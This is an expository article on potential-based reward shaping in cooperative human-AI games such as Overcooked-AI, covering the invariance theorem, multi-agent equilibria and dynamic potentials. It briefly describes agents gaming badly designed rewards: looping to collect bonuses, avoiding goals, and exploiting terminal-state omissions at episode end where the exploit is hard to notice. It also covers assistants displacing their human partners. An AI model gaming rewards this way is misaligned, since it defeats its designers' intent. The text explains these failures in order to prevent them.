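# Potential-based reward shaping in cooperative human-AI games

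## The cooperative game, the assistant and the human partner

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that led to more numerical reward more likely. Reward shaping adds rewards during the task to the reward for finishing it, so that the program learns faster or picks up a particular habit. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state of the game. Each move then receives an extra reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later reward count for less. Bonuses of this form provably don't change which policies are optimal, a guarantee that most other bonuses lack.

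In a cooperative human-AI game, one player is a learned program, called the assistant, and the other is the human partner, who is either a person or a program standing in for one. Both receive the same score, but a designer usually wants more from an assistant than a high score. In a cooking game, for example, an assistant that makes every soup alone while its partner stands in a corner may score very well, but few people would call that help. The question is whether potential-based shaping can steer the assistant towards helping without giving it an incentive to dominate its partner or take over their work.

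### States, actions and returns

A state describes the whole game at one moment. In a kitchen game, it includes where each cook stands, what each one is carrying and what is in the pots. An action is a single move. A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the game moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is very often zero.

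Training aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards in an episode (one complete play of the game) with later rewards scaled down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at the first step, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

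Discounting makes delayed rewards count for less, which matters when a partner is slow. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained their cooking programs with γ = 0.99. Even with this small discount per step, a 20-point soup that is still 20 steps from the serving counter adds only about 16.4 to the return.

### Two players and one score

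With two players, the next state and the reward depend on both players' actions. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) models the cooperative case as a two-player Markov game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that maps the state and the two actions to the next state, and a single team reward R that both players receive. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and actions. A joint policy is a pair of policies, one for each player, with a single expected return that both players share.

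Now hold the partner's policy fixed. The policy that earns the other player the highest return against it is a best response. From the assistant's side, a partner with a fixed policy is simply part of the environment, no different in the mathematics from an oven timer. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, make the step explicit by averaging over the partner's possible actions. For a single partner whose policy is π_p, the chance of reaching state s′ from state s after the assistant's action a is

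P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_p(a_p | s) · P(s′ | s, a, a_p),

where the sum runs over the partner's actions a_p. The two-player game has become an ordinary one-player problem.

Carroll and colleagues trained their assistant by having it practise with a human model, a program that imitates human play. To build the model for each kitchen, they kept between 12 and 17 recorded games between pairs of people and trained a program to predict which action a person takes in a given state, a technique known as behaviour cloning. For testing, they built a second human model from recordings that the first had never used. Programs that had practised only with themselves, known as self-play, scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with this second model, which shows that a best response to one partner can be a poor response to another.

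A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome. Suppose two cooks can make salad A for 20 points or salad B for 10, and a mixture of the two earns nothing. If both are making B, a cook who switches to A alone reduces the score to zero, so making B is an equilibrium even though both would do better if they switched together. Making A is also an equilibrium. In a game with one shared reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because no change, including a change by one player, can raise the return.

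Real kitchens have many equilibria, which *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) calls conventions. The paper uses a kitchen with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from either side of the room. Two conventions are incompatible when one player's strategy from the first and the other player's strategy from the second do not form an equilibrium. Ordinary training tends to settle on one convention, but the human partner may be following another.

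Such a mismatch does harm that is specific to cooperation. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive one, the program plans for a payoff of 3, but its human opponent makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative one, the program chooses the branch that leads to 8, assuming the human will play their part. The human goes the other way and both get 1, the worst result available.

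### Overcooked-AI

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from one game, Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues created as a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, whoever carries it. At every step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, for instance to pick up an onion. Each episode in Carroll and colleagues' tests lasted 400 steps.

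The game came with five layouts, and the differences between them matter a good deal:

- Cramped Room is a single tight space where the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter walk to some tasks than to others.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks have to get around it without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination divides the equipment so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.
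- Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle, and passing onions across it saves carrying them round.

Researchers still test on all five layouts. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, reports separate results for each. *Who is Helping Whom?*, by Biswas and colleagues, distinguishes kitchens that require cooperation, such as Forced Coordination, from those where it is optional, such as Counter Circuit. When cooperation is optional, one player can finish the job while the other idles, or the two can pass onions to each other, and the team reward may be about the same.

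Earning the 20 points for a soup takes at least nine interactions: three to pick up onions, three to drop them in the pot, and one each for the dish, the soup and the counter. The player also has to walk between them and wait for the soup to cook. A program that starts by acting more or less at random will rarely complete this sequence, and until it does, every reward is zero and it has nothing to learn from. This is called a sparse reward. *CooT* (2025) gives it as the reason designers add denser rewards by hand.

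The usual remedy is a small reward for each useful step. Carroll and colleagues rewarded placing an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and lifting a soup out with a dish. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives typical amounts of 3 points for an ingredient in the pot, 3 for a plate and 5 for a ready soup. With three ingredients, these small bonuses add up to 17 points for every 20 points of real score. The amounts are also up to the designer. In a tomato version of the game, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a single point per tomato.

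Designers also choose which player receives the bonus. In Burrito, a related cooking game, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) splits the delivery reward equally between the players but gives the shaping reward only to the player who performed the step. While the bonus lasts, the players no longer have a common interest, because each is rewarded for getting to the onions first.

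Carroll and colleagues reduced the shaping bonuses steadily to zero over the first few million steps of training. *CooT* explains that this is common practice because the bonuses are absent when the finished program plays, so a program that still depends on them can do badly. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which adds multiple recipes, notes that a bonus for filling the pot also rewards putting in the wrong ingredient. The invariance guarantee does not cover these bonuses, because they reward events rather than differences in a potential.

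### Help, dominance and displacement

The team reward alone does not show whether an assistant is a good partner, so terms for good and bad partnership need definitions that an observer could check by watching the game.

An assistant helps when its action lets the human take a step towards a soup sooner than they otherwise could, or one they couldn't otherwise take at all. In Counter Circuit, for example, the assistant can put an onion on the middle counter so that the human standing by the pot can add it without walking round to fetch one. Biswas and colleagues detect such hand-overs in a recorded game by looking for an action by one player, the giver, whose effect is a precondition for a later action by the other, the receiver. The hand-over counts as constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal and the players are not merely passing it back and forth. Counting the constructive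 hand-overs from assistant to human is a fair but incomplete measure of help, because it misses cases where the assistant helps by stepping out of the way and includes onions that the human could have fetched just as quickly.

An assistant dominates when its own choices settle the outcome and the human's make little difference. This can be tested by keeping the assistant's policy the same, varying what the human does, and checking whether anything changes, such as the route, the choice of pot or the number of soups. Carroll and colleagues describe a clear case from Coordination Ring. Their self-play programs usually played as if traffic went round the loop in only one direction. When a human came the other way, the two kept colliding until the human gave way. The researchers report this as an impression from watching games and give no count. The human in this example may still carry plenty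 of onions, but has no say in how.

People seem to mind having little influence over their partner even when the score does not suffer. In *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025), 116 people played with versions of the same trained partner. In some rounds, players could tell the partner beforehand to favour or avoid certain jobs, while in others they could see its settings but not change them. After adjusting for the score, players rated the partner they could set about 0.9 points higher for effectiveness and 0.8 higher for enjoyment on a 21-point scale. The differences are modest, and choosing settings before a round is not the same as having influence during it, but the results suggest that human partners care about more than the score.

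An assistant displaces its partner when it does work the human could and would have done, leaving them little or no part. For example, a human is holding a dish two steps from a finished soup when the assistant crosses the kitchen with its own dish, takes the soup and serves it. Whether the human could have done the work is easy to check from the layout. In Forced Coordination, the assistant cannot take over the whole job because some of the equipment is out of its reach. It is harder to check whether the human would have done the work, because that did not happen. An observer has to infer it from where the human was heading, or from how the same person plays with a partner that leaves the task to them.

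A team's division of labour can change while its score stays the same, so a first step is to count who does each job. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) paired people with a trained program in Cramped Room for 20 episodes each and kept the data of 23 of them. The program could complete most of the task on its own. Over the episodes, the humans made a growing share of the deliveries while the team's total stayed flat. They seem to have moved towards delivering and away from filling the pot, so a count of deliveries alone would overstate how much more they were doing, and the other steps need counting too. The study was presented only as a demonstration of software.

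An assistant can also fail by leaving the work to its partner rather than displacing them. Carroll and colleagues found that assistants trained from the start with a competent human model often never learned to cook properly and let the model collect the reward alone. To prevent this, they began training with self-play and introduced the human model gradually.

### A choice between working alone and passing

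In a much smaller game, the assistant holds an ingredient and chooses between helping the human and displacing them. It can work alone, which earns the team 10 points one step later, or pass the ingredient to the human, who may then deliver it and earn the team v points, also one step later. The value v may be more or less than 10. Neither option gives an immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, working alone has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and passing has a return of 0.9v if the human delivers.

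## What the invariance theorem proves for one agent and for two

A bonus of 18 for every pass would make the assistant pass the ingredient whether or not passing helped. Passing would have a return of 18 + 0.9v, which is more than the 9 for working alone even if the human never delivers anything.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a bicycle to a goal. A bonus of this kind, which had looked reasonable, led the program to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus over and over. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known failures in reward shaping to bonuses that are not differences in a potential, and proved that differences in a potential never cause such failures.

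### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns one learner in a game where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the learner's action. Whatever potential Φ the designer picks, adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ leaves exactly the same policies optimal. Φ doesn't have to be sensible. A potential that peaks when the soup is on the floor leaves the optimal policies alone just as surely as one that rises with each onion in the pot.

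The proof is short. Suppose an episode runs through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and has a return of G before shaping. Shaping adds one difference in potential per step, discounted like any other reward, so the shaped return is

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets and putting like terms together gives

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

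Every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses (mathematicians say it telescopes) to

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Only the potential of the start state, Φ(s₀), is left, and the learner can't influence where it starts. Every policy's expected return therefore falls by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best.

The proof also shows, beyond what the theorem needs, that shaping preserves the difference in expected return between any two policies as well as their order. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best before shaping still falls 2 points short afterwards. The argument also works from the middle of an episode, because in any state s shaping lowers the expected return of every available action by the same Φ(s), so the learner ranks those actions as before.

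### The passing example

Let the potential be 20 whenever the human holds the ingredient and 0 in every other state. At the start the assistant holds it, so Φ(s₀) = 0. With γ = 0.9, a pass earns a shaping reward of

0.9 × 20 − 0 = +18.

One step later the human delivers, and the potential drops back to 0. The shaping reward for that step is 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20, which is worth −18 when discounted to the start and cancels the +18 from the previous step. Passing still has a return of 0.9v, and working alone, which never changes the potential, still has a return of 9.

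The shaping rewards cancel even if the human is slow to deliver. Suppose the human holds the ingredient for one extra step. That step adds 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, or −1.8 when discounted to the start. The final −20 now comes two steps after the pass, so it is discounted to −16.2, and the total is 18 − 1.8 − 16.2 = 0. If the human instead hands the ingredient straight back, the assistant gets +18 and then a discounted −18, so passing it back and forth yields no net reward. Under the plain bonus, each round trip would have added another 18.

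A learner that has not yet seen what follows a pass has received the +18 but not the later deduction that offsets it. By moving reward earlier, a potential can influence learning without changing what is optimal.

### What the converse claims

According to the other half of the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any bonus that is not a difference in a potential may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer knows something more about the game. The proof shows how to build a game in which a given bonus leads to a suboptimal policy. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, use one with three states, where a player can go from the first state to the third either directly or through the second.

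Suppose the bonus is 1 point for entering the second state and 0 everywhere else, which no potential can produce. Suppose also that the direct route earns a real reward of 0.5 and the detour through the second state earns none. In the original game, the direct route is better, by 0.5 to 0. With the bonus, the detour is better, by 1 to 0.5. The same construction works for any bonus outside the potential form. One route gets more bonus relative to the other than a potential could produce, and giving the other route a real reward of half that excess makes the bonus change which route is better.

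The converse is a claim about all games taken together, so for one particular kitchen there may well be a harmless bonus that is not a difference in a potential. Carroll and colleagues' 3 points for putting an onion in the pot might leave the best policy in Cramped Room unchanged, but someone would have to check this for each layout. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. The potential form is the one to use when the designer can't solve the game first, which is nearly always the case when shaping is worth doing.

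### Conditions for the cancellation

The proof depends on a few conditions that are easy to break in code.

The discount factor in the shaping reward must be the one that the learner uses. If the designer shapes with a factor of 1 while the learner discounts by 0.9, a pass earns +20 and the delivery takes back only 18 after discounting. With v = 8, passing had a return of 7.2 without shaping, which was worse than working alone. Shaping raises that return to 9.2, which makes passing the better choice. The assistant would also do better with a slower human. If the human holds the ingredient for an extra step, the shaped return rises to about 10.3, because the delay reduces the discounted deduction by 1.8 but the discounted value of the soup by only 0.72.

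The proof also requires the potential Φ to be bounded. After N steps, one term in the sum, γᴺΦ(s_N), remains uncancelled. Behboudian and colleagues note that if Φ is bounded, this term vanishes as N grows, because γᴺ shrinks towards zero. A potential that grew without limit, such as the total number of onions ever moved in an endless game, would need a separate argument.

Most games end, however, so the last term does not shrink to zero. A designer removes it by giving every terminal state (any state that ends an episode) a potential of zero, as Lu and colleagues do in their definition. Without this rule, an assistant that passes the ingredient on the last step keeps its +18 even though no time is left to make the soup. The rule sets the final state's potential to 0 even though the human is holding the ingredient, so the late pass earns nothing.

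The omission can do more harm the closer the episode is to its end. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, prove that a learner planning over k steps loses at most 2γᵏΦ_max over those steps, where Φ_max is the largest size of the potential. For a potential of up to 20 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.7 points over a 400-step Overcooked episode. With 20 steps left, it is nearly 33 points, more than a soup is worth. An assistant that can observe the time left therefore has the most reason to misbehave at the end, when its mistakes are easiest to overlook in the average score.

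Finally, the policy must not affect where episodes start. A random start is fine, since the same average potential is then subtracted from every policy's return. But if a training program starts each episode with the kitchen as the previous episode left it, a policy that leaves the kitchen in a low-potential state gets a smaller deduction in the next episode. Its measured return goes up although it has served no more soup.

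### From one player to two

When a human partner joins the game, the theorem still applies if the partner's policy stays fixed, since the partner is then part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this step is correct for a fixed partner but not for a training run in which all the players are changing at once.

The test for a Nash equilibrium changes one player's policy at a time and holds the others fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the telescoping sum to this comparison. Shaping lowers a player's return by the potential of the starting state, whatever both players do. Each player therefore has the same best responses as before, and the game has the same Nash equilibria, however many of the players receive shaping.

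That last point matters here because a designer can add shaping rewards to an assistant but not to a person. When only the assistant receives them, the players no longer share a single reward, and the game becomes general-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs may differ in any way. Lu and colleagues prove invariance for all such games and let each player have a separate potential. They also prove the converse, which Devlin and Kudenko do not.

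Lu and colleagues use a different proof. Q_i(s, a₁, a₂) is the return that player i can expect after actions a₁ and a₂ in state s if everyone then follows the equilibrium. At an equilibrium, player i cannot raise the average of Q_i by changing only their own choice. Subtracting Φ_i(s) from Q_i preserves this condition, because Φ_i(s) is the same for every action. Lu and colleagues then show that Q_i − Φ_i satisfies the equation that defines expected returns in the shaped game, so an equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of the shaped game. The same argument in reverse shows that an equilibrium of the shaped game is an equilibrium of the original. Because the condition holds in each state separately, the result covers every point in the game, including the start.

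The salad example shows how potential-based shaping differs from a plain bonus. If the two cooks serve one step after choosing, salad A has a return of 18, salad B has a return of 9, and a mixture still earns nothing. Suppose only the assistant has a potential, which is 30 once it has started on B. It receives 27 for starting and loses 27 when the salad leaves the counter, so both "everyone makes A" and "everyone makes B" remain equilibria. If the potential is replaced with a flat bonus of 20 for starting B, an assistant whose partner is making A gets 18 for joining in and 20 for starting B and spoiling the salad. "Everyone makes A", the better outcome for the team, is then no longer an equilibrium.

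The proof does not establish which equilibrium the players will reach. Shaping changes what the assistant tries during training, which can lead the pair to a different equilibrium, as Devlin and Kudenko's own experiment shows.

Following Ng, Harada and Russell, Lu and colleagues also suggest that the best potential is the value of each state under optimal play or, in a game with several players, under equilibrium play. In the passing example with v = 8, that means 9 at the start, 8 once the human holds the ingredient and 10 once the assistant has begun working alone. Working alone then has an immediate shaped reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and passing has 0.9 × 8 − 9 = −1.8. The gap of 1.8 equals the gap in the original returns, so the learner can compare the two choices without looking past the first step. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the game. In practice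 the designer has to guess them, and in a game with several equilibria the guess also depends on which equilibrium the designer has in mind.

### Shaping as a first guess

A result by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, makes it clearer what kind of influence a potential has. Many learning programs keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the return that follows action a in state s. After each move, Q-learning, the standard method of this type, shifts the estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

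Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the size of the shift. Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates for as long as they learn.

In the passing example, take α = 0.5. The shaped learner passes, receives +18 and raises its estimate for passing from 0 to 9. The unshaped learner receives nothing for passing, but its table already has a value of 20 for the state in which the human holds the ingredient. That value is 18 after discounting, so its estimate for passing also rises from 0 to 9. Then the human delivers a soup worth 8. The shaped learner gets 8 − 20 = −12 and lowers its estimate for the state in which the human holds the ingredient from 0 to −6, while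 the unshaped learner lowers its estimate from 20 to 14. Both estimates fall by 6, so they still differ by 20, the potential of that state.

If a learner chooses by comparing its estimates for the actions in a state, adding the same amount to all of those estimates does not change its behaviour. This holds whether it always takes the action with the highest estimate or usually does so and otherwise acts at random. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several learners by adding every player's actions and rewards to the shared record of experience. The human player therefore can't tell the two kinds of assistant apart.

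A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which the agent replaces as it gains experience. An assistant that starts with a high estimate of the value of passing will try it more, but will keep doing it only if the number of soups delivered confirms that estimate. Designers often prefer shaping to setting the estimates directly because large programs store them in a neural network rather than a table, and it is hard to set a network's starting value for each state.

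### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, either by hand or automatically. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas in current systems both the learner and the source of guidance keep changing.

The telescoping sum can cope with this if the bookkeeping is right. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, attach a time to each potential and use

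F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the learner arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each potential again appears twice with the same value, and the return falls by Φ(s₀, t₀). This holds for one learner's optimal policies and for the equilibria of several. It even holds for a potential that never settles down, contrary to an earlier published view that the potential must converge before the learner can.

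If a potential changes during play, the program must subtract the value it used earlier instead of recomputing it. Suppose the potential for "human holds the ingredient" rises from 20 to 30 between the pass and the delivery. The assistant received +18 for the pass based on the old value, so the delivery must subtract 20. A program that looks up the current value subtracts 30 instead, which is −27 when discounted to the start. Passing then scores 9 points too low for a reason unrelated to the task.

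When the potential changes during learning, shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing different starting estimates, because estimates set at the start cannot account for later changes to the potential. Lidayan and colleagues also point out that the 2012 proof does not cover games that end, so the last step needs separate treatment when the potential changes.

### Why "pass now" is harder than "the human has it"

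The potentials so far depend on states. Much natural advice is about actions instead: pass now, don't take that plate. A designer can define a potential Φ(s, a) on pairs of state and action and use

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the learner's next action. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the learner does choose its first action. The deduction no longer falls equally on all the options.

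Suppose Φ is 5 for passing at the start and 0 for everything else, with v = 8. Shaping then deducts 5 from the return for passing, which drops from 7.2 to 2.2, so advice to pass has made passing look worse. Behboudian and colleagues' remedy is to have the learner add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates whenever it compares actions. The estimates all start at zero, so the added 5 makes the learner try passing first. In the long run it compares 2.2 + 5 = 7.2 with 9, the same returns as without shaping. But safety now depends on how the learner selects its actions as well as on the reward, so a designer can't hand the shaped reward to just any learning method.

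In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice as a way round this. It accepts any advice expressed as a reward, R_advice, and learns a potential from it during training by treating −R_advice as the reward of a second learning problem. They claimed that if this potential starts at zero, the learner needs no correction. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this claim is false. The shaping rewards from time t onwards sum to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at time t, and this is no longer zero once the learner has learned anything.

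The method's own update rule confirms the flaw. The program adjusts Φ until, on average,

−R_advice + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = 0.

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_advice. The left-hand side is the shaping reward, so once the potential has converged, the learner receives the advice as a plain bonus, which the potential form was supposed to prevent. If the advice gives a reward of 5 for passing, the return from passing is 12.2, compared with 9 for working alone.

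Behboudian and colleagues tested the point on a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser that rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the learner with dynamic advice did not settle on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. It did once it added the current potential back at each choice. But when the advice was good, the corrected learner was slower than a learner with no advice at all. Good advice pushes this potential further and further below zero, so the value the learner adds back is more negative than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which puts the recommended action at a disadvantage.

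Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The program learns the value of the advice separately, uses it to bias the choice of actions early in training, and gradually reduces that bias to zero. This sped up learning when the advice was good, and the program still reached the optimal policy when the advice was bad.

For a kitchen assistant, it is often simplest to turn advice about an action into a potential on the state the action produces. For example, "pass now" becomes a higher potential for states where the human holds the ingredient. This fails only when two actions lead to the same state and the designer cares which one the assistant used, such as placing an onion gently or throwing it.

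### A goal the assistant cannot see

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows everything relevant about the game. In practice, the human may want onion soup or tomato soup without saying which, and the assistant has to work it out from what they do. The best action then depends on the whole history of states, actions and rewards. A potential that depends only on the current state can't reward the assistant for learning what the human wants.

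Lidayan and colleagues handle this by enlarging the state. They start with a set of possible games and a probability for each, then define a new game, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state combines the physical state with the whole history. A policy in this game is a way of learning, because it specifies what to do after every possible history. The best such policy, called Bayes-optimal, has the highest expected return averaged over the possible games, counting the rewards lost while learning which game is being played. A human partner fits this scheme if each possible recipe or way of playing is treated as one of the possible games.

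The value of a position in this enlarged game can be divided into two parts. The first is what the physical state, such as standing next to the pot, would be worth to a learner with no experience. The second is the value added by what the history has revealed, such as which soup to make. A potential defined on the history can reflect either part.

The main theorem extends the 1999 result to Bayes-optimal ways of learning. A shaping reward is guaranteed to leave them unchanged if and only if it has the form γφ(history now) − φ(history one step ago). As before, the sum of these rewards telescopes, leaving only a term for the potential of the initial history. The proof of the converse again constructs, for any other shaping reward, a game in which that reward reverses the choice between two actions.

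In a small example, the human wants onion or tomato soup with equal probability, and serving the right soup is worth 20. If the assistant guesses at once, its expected return is 10. If it watches for one step to see which ingredient the human picks up and then serves, its return is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Let the potential φ be 10 for any history that reveals the recipe, except at the end of the game, and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 9 for watching and subtracts 9, after discounting, for serving, so the return is still 18. The early reward may help a novice assistant learn that watching is worthwhile. But if the assistant is already 95 per cent sure of the recipe, guessing is worth 19, one more than watching, and no potential on the history will make a Bayes-optimal assistant wait for confirmation.

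Unlike the one-agent theorem, the two-agent theorem requires that the shaping rewards be left out of the history the assistant learns from. If a trainer knows the true recipe and bases the potential on it, the shaping rewards reveal the recipe to any assistant that takes its past rewards as input. The assistant would then learn to infer the recipe from rewards that it won't receive when it works with a real person.

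Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a program that learns how to learn. The program had ten pulls on two levers, one that gave a reward with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. They set the potential to the number of times the program had pulled whichever lever gave a reward first. With this shaping, the program reached a good strategy sooner and still converged on the optimal one. When they instead added the same count directly to the reward as a bonus, the program settled on a strategy of staying with the first lever to give a reward, even when it was the worse one.

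This theorem concerns ways of learning, but most training aims only for a single good policy at the end. In that setting, a history potential creates a new problem at the end of each episode. The usual fix is to set the final potential to zero, but if the potential measures knowledge, this counts everything the program has learned as lost. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the final term becomes harmless on its own if the potential is bounded and never decreases over training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the most it can add to any policy's return is arbitrarily small.

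An example is Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rewarding the car for its distance from the valley floor taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential on states preserved the optimal policy but did not help the car learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed to reduce the effect of lucky runs, got the car to the goal sooner and did not distract it. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, as they do in Overcooked, where each lasts 400 steps. In Mountain Car, reaching the goal ends an episode early, so the reward on the final step had to include the rest of the shaping reward.

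## The case for steering by potentials: choosing among equilibria

A potential can't add or remove equilibria in a game. But a cooperative game often has several, and a training run ends in at most one. Which one depends a good deal on what the players happen to try early on, and a potential changes what they try. A designer who prefers one of the existing equilibria can therefore use a potential to make training more likely to end there.

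Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out to show that shaping can influence which equilibrium is reached when several learners share a game. For a single learner, the only benefit of shaping is faster learning.

### Two equilibria when a delivery is worth 12

In the passing example, suppose the human's delivery is worth v = 12. Working alone still returns 9, and passing returns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 if the human delivers.

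"Pass and deliver" is an equilibrium. An assistant that switched to working alone would lower the return from 10.8 to 9, and a human who stopped delivering would lower it to 0. "Work alone while the human idles" is also an equilibrium. Here the human's policy is to do nothing with the ingredient even if it arrives. Given that policy, an assistant that switched to passing would earn 0 instead of 9. The human can't gain by switching either, because the assistant never passes the ingredient.

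The second equilibrium is a case of displacement and lowers the team's score by 1.8 points. It is also fragile, because if the human held the ingredient even once, delivering it would clearly be worthwhile. But the assistant never hands it over, so the human never learns this. The stricter definition of equilibrium in Lu and colleagues' proof, which applies to every state separately, would rule this joint policy out. The two players stay there because they lack experience, and shaping can change which experiences they have.

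A learner can fall into this trap without making any mistake. Passing beats working alone only if the human delivers at least five times in six, since 10.8 × 5/6 = 9. A beginner who delivers half the time makes passing worth 5.4. An assistant that measures this accurately will stop passing, and the human then gets no more practice. (If v were below 10, "pass and deliver" would not be an equilibrium at all, and no potential could make it one.)

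### How many chances the human gets

Wellman and Hu found that the joint policy a group of learners settles on is highly sensitive to their initial beliefs. Devlin and Kudenko connect this finding to shaping. A potential has the same effect on a learner as a set of initial estimates, so it should influence which joint policy the group settles on.

The potential of 20 for states where the human holds the ingredient amounts to an initial estimate of 20 for those states. For simplicity, suppose the assistant already knows that working alone returns 9, and that it values passing at 0.9 times its current estimate for the passed state. At first, passing looks worth 18, so the assistant passes.

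Suppose the human idles and the episode ends with no reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls halfway to zero, from 20 to 10. Passing now looks worth 9, the same as working alone. If the assistant breaks the tie by passing again and the human idles again, the estimate falls to 5. Passing then looks worth 4.5, so the assistant goes back to working alone, having given the human two chances to discover what the ingredient is for.

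A human who delivers on the second trial raises the estimate from 10 to 11, so passing looks worth 9.9. Each further delivery brings the estimate closer to 12, and the pair settles into passing. A human who is ready only on the third trial has to wait for the assistant to pass at random. One such pass, followed by a delivery, raises the estimate from 5 to 8.5, but passing then looks worth only about 7.7. That value rises above 9 only after a second random pass and delivery.

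The designer can give the human more time by increasing the potential, but each doubling adds only one trial, so ten trials would require a potential of 5,120. Slower learning works better. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the original potential of 20, the human gets seven trials before working alone looks better again.

A third option is to raise the potential between episodes, which dynamic shaping allows. After two idle trials, raising it from 20 to 35 makes passing look worth 18 again, and another increase of 15 will do the same after two more idle trials. But in each idle trial, the team forgoes the 9 points it could have earned if the assistant had worked alone.

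The fading pull is also a safeguard. If the person has left the keyboard, the assistant should give up and make the soup itself. It does so with a fixed potential, but not with a flat bonus for passing.

The case for steering is strongest when the two options are equally good. Suppose v is 10, so that passing and working alone both return 9. This resembles the kitchens where cooperation is optional, such as Counter Circuit. If the human delivers every time, the estimate for the passed state falls from 20 to 15, then 12.5, then 11.25, but never reaches 10. Passing always looks slightly better than working alone, so the assistant keeps passing. Without the potential, the estimate would start at zero and approach 10 from below, so passing would always look slightly worse. The potential can therefore include the human permanently without reducing the team's reward, although random variation in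 the rewards would blur such small differences in a real kitchen.

### An experiment with a safe option and a risky one

Devlin and Kudenko tested equilibrium selection in a small game they adapted from one by Boutilier. The first player begins by choosing between a safe branch, which always earns 9, and a risky one. In the risky branch, both players simultaneously choose a or b, earning 10 if they match and −10 if they don't.

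The game has three equilibria: taking the safe branch, matching on a and matching on b. A mismatch isn't an equilibrium, because the first player could do better by choosing the safe branch. The risk is worth taking only if the players match more than 95 per cent of the time, because the average payoff is then above 9. Two beginners choosing at random match half the time and average 0, so the safe branch is tempting for much the same reason as working alone in the passing example.

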